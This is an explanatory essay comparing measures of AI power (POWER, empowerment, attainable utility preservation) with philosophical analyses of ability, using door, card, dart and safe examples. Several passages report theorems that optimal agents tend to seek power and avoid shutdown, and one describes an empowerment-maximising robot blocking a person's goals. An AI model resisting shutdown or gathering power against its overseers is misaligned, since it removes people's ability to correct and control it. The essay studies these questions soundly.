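# When an AI "can" do something: ability, know-how and the definition of power

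## What measures of AI power count

In research on artificial intelligence, a measure of power is a number that expresses how much an agent could bring about from its current situation. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a person. AI safety researchers want such measures because they fear that capable systems will gather power and that people will gradually lose it to the systems they rely on. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give both concerns as reasons for a formal measure. Philosophers have long asked a related question about what it takes for someone to be able to do something. Every measure of power assumes an answer, usually without stating it, because counting or weighing the outcomes open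 to an agent requires first deciding which outcomes those are.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a locked door with two buttons beside it. Pressing red and then blue opens the door. The robot's arm can press both buttons, but its control program always presses red, so the robot will never open the door. The common measures of power still count the open door among the robot's options, and they give this robot the same score as one that opens the door on its first attempt.

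### The setting: Markov decision processes

The measures share a mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and in this setting a goal is a reward function. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

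A policy specifies what an agent does in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there. An optimal policy has the highest value for a given reward function R, and its value from state s is written V*_R(s, γ), where γ is the discount factor. Every reward function over a finite set of states has at least one optimal policy, but this does not guarantee that a real program could find it.

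The door example is a process with four states. In Locked, pressing red leads to Primed and pressing blue does nothing. In Primed, blue leads to Open and red leads back to Locked. In Open, either button shuts the door and returns the robot to Locked. The robot can also wait, which leaves it where it is, or switch itself off, which takes it to Off. It then stays in Off, because no action has any effect there.

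### Three measures and a four-state example

The simplest measure counts reachable states, which are those that some sequence of the agent's actions leads to. Counting its current state, the robot can reach all four states from Locked, Primed or Open, but only one from Off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a measure that also reflects what the states are worth to an agent with a goal. They adopt a view from the philosophy of power on which having power means being able to achieve a range of goals. So they draw a reward function at random, work out what an optimal policy for it would obtain from s, and average over all the draws. Two corrections follow. The agent had no say in starting at s, so they subtract R(s), and because total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, they rescale:

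POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over goals R drawn from the chosen distribution. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In Off, the robot collects the same reward forever, worth 1/2 on average, so the expected value is (1/2)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the initial 1/2 leaves (1/2) × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front gives a POWER of 1/2. In Primed, each of the four states is one step away and the robot can stay in any of them, so the optimal policy for each goal moves to the one with the highest reward and stays there. The highest of k uniform draws averages k/(k + 1), so the POWER of Primed is 4/5, whatever the discount.

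POWER at Locked is slightly harder to calculate because Open is two steps away. If the robot values only the very next step (γ close to 0), it has three states to choose from and its POWER is 3/4. If it is very patient (γ close to 1), the extra step makes almost no difference and its POWER rises to 4/5. The same holds for Open, from which Primed is two steps away.

Empowerment leaves goals out altogether. It borrows the idea of channel capacity from information theory: the largest amount of information, in bits, that a sender can get through to a receiver each time they use the channel. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, treats the agent's actions as what goes into the channel and its later sensor readings as what comes out. In the door example the robot sees the state it is in, so the readings are just the later states. The formula is

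empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where I(A; S′), the mutual information, is how much an observer who sees the later state S′ learns about which action A the agent took, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each action. The capacity is zero if every action leads to the same next state, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the calculation as essentially a count of different next states. In a world without chance it is exactly the base-2 logarithm of that count. In Locked the robot has four actions, but waiting and pressing blue come to the same thing, which leaves three outcomes and log2 3, or 1.58 bits. Over two steps it can end in any of the four states, and the figure is 2 bits.

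| State | Reachable states | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ near 1 | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Primed | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Open | 4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |
| Off | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In a world this small the measures mostly agree, and Off comes last on all of them. They differ in an environment described by Turner and colleagues, where an agent may end up in one of two rooms, each with a pair of states to move between. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either state, but in the left-hand room it must leave the upper state each time it enters. Counting states gives both rooms a score of two. POWER ranks the left-hand room lower because the agent cannot stay in its upper state. The right-hand room has a POWER of 2/3, while the left-hand room,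 measured from its lower state, has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

Empowerment does not measure whether a person's options are worth having. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. One robot assistant opens the way to the goals, while another blocks them and offers a board of seven switches that serve none of them. With the board, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the helpful assistant, there are only 13 histories (four goals, each reached at one of three moments, or no goal at all), or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the board.

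Attainable utility preservation uses similar ingredients to restrain the agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method in which the agent earns reward for its task but incurs a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could meet a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. For each auxiliary goal, the penalty measures the difference between the value the agent could attain after the action and the value it could attain after doing nothing, whether it is a gain or a loss. Turner gave an example to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in which an agent can shove a box into a corner, where it will stay for good, or walk a slightly longer way round. The shove changes the agent's prospects for many random goals, so the penalty favours the detour. In one test environment where shutdown was the default, the agent let it happen for many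 settings of the penalty, because staying on would have raised what it could attain compared with doing nothing.

### The best policy as a stand-in for the agent

The table has no column for the robot's control program. Every figure in it holds for the robot that only presses red. The reason differs slightly between measures.

Turner and colleagues define a state as reachable after an action if the agent then reaches it with positive probability under at least one continuation. The count therefore includes states that the agent could reach only by a long or obscure route, or only with a very small probability.

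POWER assumes a perfect planner because it uses V* and draws the goal before picking the best policy. The imagined agent knows its goal, knows where every action leads, and makes no mistakes in working out what to do. If we instead fix a single policy before drawing the goal, that policy collects a weighted average of rewards that are each worth 1/2 in expectation, so every state in the table scores 1/2, including Off. Everything above 1/2 in the POWER columns therefore comes from perfect planning. The red-pressing robot behaves the same way whatever goal anyone gives it, so if the formula used the robot's own policy instead of the optimal one (the idea behind agent-relative power), the robot would score no higher in front of the door than switched off.

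Empowerment is also defined as a maximum, taken over ways of choosing actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that the measure concerns potential actions, which the agent may take but need not. *Empowerment* adds that the choice of actions that achieves the capacity differs from the one that governs an empowerment-driven agent, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a device for scoring the state. To use a channel's full capacity, a sender has to know what the channel does with each input. The measure assumes this knowledge, since it assigns the robot 1.58 bits even though the robot has none of it. Attainable utility preservation makes the same assumption for its auxiliary goals, because the ideal version of its penalty compares the best the agent could do for each goal with and without the action.

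Researchers have good reason to make this assumption. An optimal policy depends only on the environment and the goal, so they can prove theorems without modelling the agent's architecture, training data or habits. The central result of Turner and colleagues is one such theorem. Suppose that, after some relabelling of states, everything the agent could do from state s′ corresponds to something it could do from state s, and that s may also offer more. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most goals. "Most" here means that if we take any distribution over goals and shuffle which states get which rewards, in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour s as favour s′. This holds because exchanging the rewards of matching states turns each version that favours s′ into one that favours s. Turner and colleagues use a related theorem to conclude that agents which maximise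 average reward tend to avoid being shut down, since a shutdown state leads nowhere else.

The optimal policy also sets an upper limit, V*, on what any agent can get from a state. That limit may be enough for an engineer who wants to know the worst that a system could do with a given set of permissions. It is less useful for the second worry, the loss of human power, because people do not play optimally either, and a measure based on optimal play will overstate the control they have kept. The measure that Heitzig and Potham devised, on which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build, avoids this assumption. It uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each goal, good or bad, to compute the probability that this behaviour reaches the goal. For the red-pressing robot and the goal of opening the door, that probability is zero. The drawback is that someone has to supply the model.

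Turner and colleagues prove their theorems only for optimal policies in finite processes that the agent observes fully. They grant that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner said on AXRP that for this reason the paper should not by itself much change anyone's view of real-world AI risk. His thesis extends the theorems to many suboptimal decision procedures. This extension concerns what a broad class of agents tends to choose, not how much one particular agent could bring about.

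In the same interview, Turner and Filan discuss an extension of POWER to games with several players. Under this extension, two bad chess players each have the power to win, because each could beat the other's actual moves by replying perfectly. Their total power shrinks as they improve. Filan found this odd, and it is odd if "power" is supposed to track what these two players can do. Turner also observes that an agent will not seek power if it knows how to bring about only some outcomes and has no idea how to carry out the power-seeking plans. He says such plans are not "cognitively accessible". The formula for POWER has no term for whether a plan is accessible in this sense.

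### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises five challenges to these theorems. None is aimed at the assumption of perfect planning, and the closest is what he calls the wise fool problem. Arguments for AI catastrophe, he writes, treat artificial agents as wise enough to disempower humanity but foolish enough for simple reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) to model their thinking. An agent that could outwit humanity would presumably also reason about whether it should. Thorstad objects that the models attribute too little thought to the agent, which is nearly the reverse of the worry that the formula assumes thinking the red-pressing robot never does.

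The retitled version of June 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has no separate section on the wise fool problem. Thorstad (2026) notes there that many arguments assume artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them, says that this may not be obvious, and sets the matter aside. His three remaining challenges concern the step from the theorems to catastrophe. The first is that the theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs agents that want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The second is that facts about shuffled versions of an agent's values reveal little about what it will do with its actual values. The third is that the threat may be easy to remove.

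This last challenge bears directly on measurement. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. In the door example, replacing Off with nine freely connected sleeping states would raise the sleeping robot's POWER from 1/2 to 9/10, higher than that of any state in the table. Defenders of the theorems can accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which would then be an easy way to neutralise them. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sleeping states as similar and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second reply, which is the more believable, but it abandons the counting argument. The number of states then shows little about power until someone decides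 which differences between them matter, a problem that also arises in ranking sets of options. Thorstad also notes that power in this sense is compatible with a selfless wish to benefit humanity, and he calls for future work to define "power-seeking" precisely. He does not ask whether the agent could find the policy on which its POWER score is based.

### Three readings of "can"

"Can" covers at least three claims, and the measures differ in which one they use. To see how these claims differ, now suppose the door's blue button is worn and works one time in a hundred, and that a failed press jams the lock permanently.

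It is still physically possible for the robot to open the door, because some sequence of its actions leads to Open with a probability above zero. The count of reachable states uses this sense of possibility, so it still includes Open despite what happened to the button.

The best policy is still to press red, then blue, but it now works once in a hundred attempts, where before it worked every time. V* for the goal of opening the door falls with the odds, so POWER and the ideal penalty in attainable utility preservation both take the odds into account. Empowerment in Primed stays at 2 bits, because an observer can infer that the robot pressed blue as surely from a jammed lock as from an open door. All three measures still assume the best possible choice of actions, and none of them distinguishes between robots with the same arm.

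An outcome is a feasible option for an agent if the agent, with its own information, search and skill, would reliably bring it about if it tried. When the button is new, opening the door is a feasible option for the robot that knows the order of the buttons but not for one that only presses red, which has no chance of opening it. When the button is worn, the robot that knows the order has one chance in a hundred and the red-pressing robot still has none, so opening the door is a feasible option for neither. Even so, an observer who happened to see the robot that knows the order succeed might well conclude that it can open the door.

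## A lucky dart and a drawn card: success without control

Whether that observer would be right depends on what "can" means. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer gave influential statements of the view that a person can do something if she does it in at least one possible situation that agrees with the actual one in the relevant facts. Philosophers call such situations possible worlds, and they call a world accessible if it agrees with the actual one in those facts. On this view the robot can open the door, and nobody needs to watch it succeed to know this. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, calls this the existential analysis, because it requires only that there is an accessible world where the person does the thing.

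Which facts matter depends on the conversation. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) borrows Kratzer's example, "Hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the local soil and climate are compatible with hydrangeas growing. When the subject is an animal or a person, speakers usually hold fixed its body and immediate surroundings, so a swallow can fly but a penguin cannot. In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are the facts held fixed, so counting reachable states amounts to applying the existential analysis to each state in turn.

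### The dart and the putt

The standard objection goes back to the British philosopher Anthony Kenny. A poor darts player hits the bull's-eye once. Since he has just hit it, there is a possible situation in which he does, yet most people would hesitate to say that he can. Kenny also admitted that he could not spell "seize". He guessed the order of the "e" and the "i" and was right half the time. On those occasions, he argued, he correctly spelled a word that he could not spell.

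In Mandelkern's version, a five-year-old named Susie throws darts wildly and hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. Before one of these throws, she says she is able to hit it. On the existential analysis, this is plainly true, but Mandelkern reports that people find it false, unlikely or impossible to settle, and that nobody seems to think it clearly true.

The relevant probability is that of success given an attempt. Mandelkern rejects the simpler requirement that the act itself be reasonably likely, using the example of Sylvia, a professor halfway through a lecture, who is able to take off her shoes and leave the room although she almost certainly won't. Sylvia would succeed if she tried, whereas Susie is about to try and will probably fail.

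This points towards the conditional analysis, on which a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin offered a counterexample to that as well, in which a good golfer misses an easy putt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains, it is false that he would have holed the putt if he had tried, because he did try and missed. Yet he is still a good golfer and presumably had the ability to hole it. The existential analysis can accommodate him, since it requires only one possible world in which he holes the putt, but the same leniency makes it count Susie as able too. A single attempt is poor evidence of whether either of them has the ability.

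### The card and the word "or"

Kenny's card case raises a deeper problem. Alice has shuffled an ordinary deck, put it face down, and is about to draw a card at random. She can draw a card that is red or black, since every card is one or the other. But Kenny denies that she can draw a red card, and he also denies that she can draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour.

These judgements cannot all be true if "can" expresses ordinary possibility. In standard notation, ◇A means that A is true in at least one accessible world. If ◇(A or B) holds, then "A or B" is true in some accessible world w, so at least one of A and B is true in w. If A is true there, ◇A holds, and if B is true there, ◇B holds. So ◇(A or B) implies that ◇A or ◇B holds. Logicians call this law distribution over "or".

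The proof works for any set of accessible worlds. A defender of the existential analysis could handle Susie's dart by treating worlds with lucky throws as inaccessible. No similar restriction helps with Alice, because if she draws a card in some accessible world, that card has a colour, and the analysis implies that she can draw a card of that colour.

Kenny's verdict also conflicts with the principle that people can do whatever they actually do. Alice will draw either a red card or a black one, so by that principle one of the two claims Kenny denies must be true. The conflict is not specific to cards. Santorio's *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* describes a darts player, Clem, who reliably hits the board but has no control over where. She is able to hit the top or the bottom part of the board, but it sounds wrong to say that she is able to hit the top, or that she is able to hit the bottom.

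### Ability as a guarantee

Logicians responded by giving "can" two layers, so that an agent can bring about a result if it has some action available and that action leads to the result in every world where the agent performs it. Mark Brown built a logic of ability on this pattern in 1988. Marc Pauly's coalition logic extends it to groups, so that a coalition can bring about a result if its members have a joint choice that ensures it whatever everyone else does. The same idea underlies alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to reason about systems with several interacting agents. Troquard (2021), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, describes ability in that logic as having an action or strategy that would ensure the result.

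The difference from the existential analysis is easy to state in terms of probability. For a set of outcomes X, let P(X | a) be the chance of ending in X after action a. In a world with finitely many outcomes,

X is reachable if the maximum over a of P(X | a) is above 0;

X is guaranteed if the maximum over a of P(X | a) is 1.

A drawn card is red or black with probability 1, red with probability 1/2 and black with probability 1/2. Alice can therefore guarantee "red or black" but neither colour alone, as Kenny said. The proof of distribution fails at the step from one world to one colour, because a single action now has several possible outcomes. Each is red or black, but they need not all be the same colour. The definition also excludes Susie's dart and Kenny's spelling.

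However, a guarantee can depend more on the surroundings than on the agent. In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio imagines a mediocre darts player, Ben, whose friend Camille is a magician. As soon as Ben throws the dart, she will use a spell to steer it to the target. Throwing the dart therefore guarantees a hit, but on at least one natural reading, "Ben is able to hit the target" does not sound true. A logic of agency can rule out extreme cases of this kind. The logic Troquard uses has an axiom that no agent brings about a tautology, since a tautology would be true anyway. The axiom does not cover Ben's case, because the dart won't hit the target unless he throws it.

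Ben's case may be less of a problem for a measure of power than for the meaning of "able". He decides whether the dart hits the target by deciding whether to throw. Anyone worried about what he might do with a dart should include the hit among his options while Camille is there to help.

### The card in the measures

To model the card case as a Markov decision process, suppose Alice names a position in the deck, from 1 to 52. A machine then shuffles the cards and gives her the one in that position, and its colour is the final state. The shuffle has to come after her choice, because otherwise some positions would already hold red cards and her difficulty would be not knowing which. In a second version, the deck lies face up and nobody shuffles it, so she can take whichever colour she likes.

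| | Shuffled after her choice | Face up |
|---|---|---|
| Colours she can reach | 2 | 2 |
| Colours she can guarantee | 0 | 2 |
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The count of reachable states is the only measure that gives Alice the same score in both versions, because a probability of 1/2 is enough for each colour to count as reachable.

POWER is lower with the shuffled deck because even an optimal policy cannot control which colour is drawn, so it gets the average of two random rewards. POWER is therefore 1/2, the same as for the robot that had switched itself off. With the deck face up, an optimal policy picks the more valuable colour, and POWER is 2/3.

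Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later states. It is zero with the shuffled deck because every position Alice could name gives the same distribution over colours. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about the colour whether or not they know which position she named, and this is true whatever probabilities she uses to choose between positions.

The count is wrong because it includes every outcome chance could produce, even those Alice can't influence. It also depends on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. If the final states are individual cards instead of colours, the number of reachable outcomes rises from 2 to 52, but Alice still has no influence over which one occurs, so her empowerment is still zero. Adding randomness to an environment can raise the number of reachable states without giving the agent any new control.

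Counting only guaranteed states avoids this, but it leaves out everything short of certainty. A compromise is to weight each outcome by the agent's best chance of bringing it about and add up the weights. With the shuffled deck, this gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the colours and 52 × 1/52 = 1 for the individual cards. The total is always 1 when the agent's actions make no difference, because the weights are then the probabilities of the outcomes, which sum to 1. With the deck face up, the total is 2 for the colours and 52 for the cards. This weighting still assumes the best choice of action for each outcome, as the common measures do, but it no longer counts noise in the environment as power.

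### Ninety-five putts in a hundred

Suppose Austin's golfer holes 95 of every 100 short putts. His best chance of holing the next one is 0.95, so he cannot guarantee it. If ability means being able to guarantee success, then he cannot hole short putts. That definition puts him in the same class as Susie, whose best chance of success is 0.001.

Almost everything that people do would fail this test. Schwarz (2021), in *Ability, control, and chance*, points out that, according to quantum mechanics, someone who tries to jump has a tiny chance of not leaving the ground. We would still say that she can jump ten centimetres, so a definition that requires a probability of 1 is too strict. Quantum mechanics also gives her a tiny chance of jumping thirty metres, and on the existential analysis that seems to be enough for her to be able to do it. A definition that requires only a probability above 0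 is therefore too weak.

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) develops a view that uses the range in between. In a simplified form, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. The golfer succeeds in 95% of such situations and Susie in 0.1%. If Alice can intend to draw a particular colour at all, she succeeds half the time, and she always succeeds when she intends to draw a red or black card. Any threshold above 50% and up to 95% therefore gives the verdicts that Kenny and Austin wanted. Distribution over "or" fails on this view because two success rates below the threshold can add up to one above it.

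At a threshold of 50%, Alice can draw either colour and Kenny can spell "seize". Jaster does not want one fixed threshold for every purpose. She thinks any adequate account must explain degrees of ability and how ability claims vary with context. Someone building a measure therefore has to choose a threshold and decide which situations are relevant. The golfer's 95% might come from calm mornings on a familiar course, and the figure could be much lower in a gale.

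Thresholds also complicate planning. If two steps are each guaranteed whatever happened before, a plan that consists of both is guaranteed too, but a plan made of reliable steps may not be reliable. If the golfer's putts are independent, he holes ten in a row with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With a threshold of 90%, he can hole each of the ten putts but not all ten. This is a reasonable thing to say about a golfer, but a measure based on feasible options then has to assess a long plan as a whole, because an agent that can do every step may be unable to carry out the plan.

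Empowerment needs no threshold. Suppose the golfer can also putt wide on purpose and never holes the ball by accident when he does. His empowerment is then about 0.86 bits, compared with 1 bit for a golfer who never misses. Susie, who can aim at the bull's-eye or deliberately throw away from it, has about 0.0005 bits. This ranking is sensible, but empowerment can stay high when the one outcome that matters is very unlikely, as with the worn door button in the previous section.

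### Separate senses for lucky success

Some philosophers keep the link between success and ability by distinguishing two kinds of ability, which Alfred Mele calls simple and intentional. Anyone who does something at a certain time has the simple ability to do it then, even if by accident. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able, in the simple sense, to roll it. Intentional ability implies simple ability but also requires some control over the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control it requires, and the encyclopedia entry suggests that the two kinds of ability may be the ends of a scale.

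Troquard gives a logic for tracking simple ability over time. In one version, any success confirms an ability and any failed attempt disconfirms it, and the latest verdict stands, however unrepresentative the result, until new evidence reverses it. Under these rules, Susie counts as able to hit the bull's-eye after her lucky throw, until she next misses, while the golfer counts as unable to hole short putts after his one failure, until he holes the next. Troquard lets a system's designer decide what counts as confirmation, so a designer could require a run of successes instead.

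Schwarz also distinguishes two readings of "can", but he keeps the existential analysis for both. Accidental success counts on the weaker reading but not on the stronger one, because the conversational context restricts what counts as doing the thing in question. For instance, someone who speaks of opening a lock may mean opening it non-accidentally. Schwarz thinks the control this requires is a matter of the agent knowing what she would have to do. His approach also offers a way to avoid the proof about "or", since Alice can non-accidentally draw a red-or-black card without non-accidentally drawing a red card or non-accidentally drawing a black one.

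Ordinary speech also supports the weaker reading. Schwarz's example is "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds". People accepted this as true, although Bolt ran that time only in very particular conditions and had little control over hitting it exactly. Under a demanding success threshold, he would lack the ability. Jaster could lower the threshold when the topic is world records, but the example shows that "can" sometimes describes the best that someone might achieve, much as an optimal policy does. The weak sense and the optimal policy therefore both suit a worst-case estimate of what a system might do.

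Schwarz is unsure how far the weak sense extends. He describes a machine that fires a dart in an apparently random direction when someone, say Bob, presses its button. If a fixed calculation determines the direction, and the machine is in a state where pressing the button would produce a bull's-eye, he thinks Bob can hit the bull's-eye by pressing it. If the direction is truly random and Bob does not press the button, Schwarz's theory still implies that Bob could have hit the bull's-eye, but he worries that this may be wrong. He has the same doubt about a program that takes any text and returns a random string of symbols. Given *War and Peace* in Russian, the program could return an English translation. If we measured ability by counting reachable states, we would have to include that translation among the things the program can produce, along with every other text of the same length.

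Schwarz considers solving the problem by excluding what Lewis called quasi-miracles, remarkable events that have a very low probability. He is not satisfied, because the dart machine would then be unable to hit the bull's-eye but able to hit an equally improbable, unremarkable spot on the wall.

### What depends on the agent

Santorio separates luck from ability in another way. In *Ability as Dependence Modality* he keeps the requirement that the agent succeeds in some accessible world, and adds that whether she succeeds must depend on her own features, given the laws of nature and some background facts. He illustrates this with a small causal model in which every variable is 0 or 1. The player intends to throw (I), is skilled (S) and has luck on her side (C), and the background conditions are good (B). Whether she throws well (T) and whether she hits the target (H) follow from two equations:

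T = min(I, max(S, C))

H = min(B, T)

The maximum means that either skill or luck is enough for a good throw, and the minimum means that both of its terms are required. Suppose the player intends to throw and conditions are good, so I and B are both 1. If S is 1, H is 1 whatever the value of C. If S is 0, H equals C, so the result depends on luck. In this case Santorio counts "she is able to hit the target" as neither true nor false.

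His evidence for this gap comes from negative sentences. It sounds contradictory to say that Ava is not able to hit the target on this throw but will hit it by luck. If ability were simply a guarantee of success, the sentence would be consistent, because she could lack the guarantee and still be lucky. Santorio's account explains why the sentence is odd. It also accounts for sentences with "or", because whether Clem hits the board depends on her, but whether she hits its top part does not.

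Under his definition, the agent's features must settle the result completely, which seems to bring back the problem of the golfer. Background conditions can account for the remaining 5%. If the misses come from hidden bumps in the green, speakers can take a smooth green for granted, and then the golfer's skill is sufficient. But this flexibility can also make luck count as ability. Santorio notes that it is awkward to say that Ava is able to win a fair lottery. He says the sentence can become true if only people whose names begin with "A" may win, because speakers then take it for granted that her ticket comes up. This may be acceptable in conversation, but a measure of power would need its background conditions fixed before anyone computed a score.

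### Does "can" require control at all?

Mandelkern thinks Kenny was wrong and that success, however lucky, proves ability. He argues from judgements about probability. If we ask how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit the bull's-eye at three o'clock, he says, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control or a good chance of success, the answer should be zero, because she certainly has neither. On Santorio's account, the question should sound ill-formed, like asking how likely it is that someone who never drank has quit drinking.

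People might be answering the simpler question of whether Susie will hit the bull's-eye. To rule this out, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. Her chance of hitting the bull's-eye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit it stays at 0.1%. In another example, Ginger makes 10% of her free throws and is 50% likely to take the next one. The chance that she will score is 5%, but the chance that she can score is 10%. In each case, the chance that someone can do something equals the chance that she succeeds if she tries, as some kind of conditional analysis would predict.

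He treats the card in the same way. He agrees that nobody should assert that Alice can draw a red card, but he thinks this is because it is hard to imagine what trying to draw one would involve. If she wrongly believes that concentrating on a colour might help, the idea of trying makes sense, although she has no more control than before. He says there is then a 50% chance that she can draw a red card and a 50% chance that she can draw a black one. One of the two claims is true, although nobody knows which, so "can" still distributes over "or".

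The evidence for this is limited. Mandelkern relies on his own judgements and some informal polling, and he reports that some people who shared his view of Susie had no clear view of the card. His conclusion also covers only single occasions. He allows that a general claim such as "Susie can hit bull's-eyes" may involve control, since control may just be regularly succeeding when one tries. This is close to Jaster's view of ability.

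For measuring power, the dispute over the word "can" matters less than a number both sides use, the chance that an agent succeeds if it tries. Mandelkern treats this chance as the probability that the agent can do the thing on this occasion, while Jaster compares a success rate of this kind with a threshold. Counting reachable states only records whether the chance is above zero, and counting guarantees only records whether it is one. If Mandelkern is right about the card, Alice can draw exactly one of the two colours. This matches her total of 1 when each colour is weighted by her best chance of drawing it. On Jaster's view with a threshold of 90%, neither colour is a feasible option for Alice, but the short putt is one for the golfer.

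## A safe with an unknown code: a winning action the agent cannot identify

An agent faces a safe with a four-digit code. One of the 10,000 possible codes, say 7291, opens the door. The agent can dial any code but doesn't know which is right, and it has only one attempt because a wrong code jams the lock permanently. Alice would have had the same problem in the card example if the machine had shuffled the deck before she named a position. Her only difficulty would have been not knowing where the red cards were.

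The lock involves no randomness, so dialling 7291 is certain to open it. If ability means having an action that guarantees the result, then the agent can open the safe. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, uses a safe to show the problem with this definition. He writes that any person of normal abilities is physically able to dial the combination, but that it would be highly misleading to claim that a person who doesn't know it could open the safe that way. The planning programs of his day typically made this mistake by treating an agent as able to achieve anything that one of its physically possible actions would bring about.

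### Knowing which action to take

One could repair such a program by making knowledge of the combination a precondition for dialling it. Moore thinks this is too specific, because it obscures a general requirement that also applies to dialling a telephone number, which is that the agent has to know which action to take. He therefore defines "can" for simple actions by two conditions. The agent must know what action a description refers to, and it must know that performing this action will bring about the goal.

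The agent at the safe meets the second condition for the description "dial the combination", since it knows that dialling the combination would open the door. It fails the first, because it cannot work out from the description which way to turn the dial. Moore wants a description that the agent can execute as a computer executes a program, such as "dial 7291". Without this restriction, a modeller could credit any agent with the ability to open the safe by adding an action called "dial the combination" to its list.

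Logicians express the difference by the order of two symbols. Let K mean "the agent knows that" and let ∃x mean "there is an action x such that". Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, a survey of logics of knowledge, contrasts two patterns, which for the safe become:

K ∃x (x opens the safe)

∃x K (x opens the safe)

The first means that the agent knows that some action works. The second means that there is a particular action that the agent knows works. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. A detective who knows that somebody committed a murder, but not who did, has only the first kind.

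In these logics, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information. The first formula is therefore true, because for each of the 10,000 possible codes there is an action that opens the safe. The second is false, because no single action opens the safe whichever code is right.

### Uniform strategies

In alternating-time temporal logic, an agent is able to do something if it has a strategy, or policy, that ensures it. The logic has several versions, which treat the safe differently. The model has 10,000 closed states, one for each code, plus an Open state and a Jammed state. Dialling x when the code is c leads to Open if x = c and to Jammed otherwise. The relation ~ links any two states that the agent cannot tell apart, so it links all the closed states to one another.

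Under perfect information, a strategy can specify a different action for each state, so "dial c when the code is c" is a strategy that always opens the safe. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, describe this kind of ability as what an agent might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

Under imperfect information, a strategy s has to be uniform, which means that it prescribes the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart:

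s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~ q′

The strategy "dial c when the code is c" violates this condition. If the agent has to dial something, it has 10,000 uniform strategies, one for each code it might dial.

Uniformity alone does not change the verdict, however. "Dial 7291" is a uniform strategy, since it prescribes the same action in all the closed states, and it opens this safe. The verdict depends on which starting states the strategy has to succeed from. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting Protocol* (2022) defines two kinds of ability in terms of the runs that a strategy can produce. For objective ability, every run from the actual state must reach the goal. For subjective ability, every run from every state the agent considers possible must reach it. The agent at the safe has objective but not subjective ability to open it, because each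 code fails in 9,999 of the 10,000 states it considers possible.

Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective version, partly because it suits card games. A bridge player wants a way of playing that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. It doesn't help her that some line of play would beat the hand they actually hold.

*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes three versions. The basic one requires only a uniform strategy. The *de dicto* version also requires the agent to know that a strategy for its goal exists, and the *de re* version requires a strategy that the agent knows will work. For the safe, the *de dicto* condition adds nothing, since the agent already knows that one of the codes is right. Wang reports a related difficulty, which he credits to the logician Andreas Herzig. Adding a "knows that" operator to alternating-time temporal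 logic yields only the K ∃x pattern, because the ability operator already contains "there is a strategy" and the new operator can only go in front of it.

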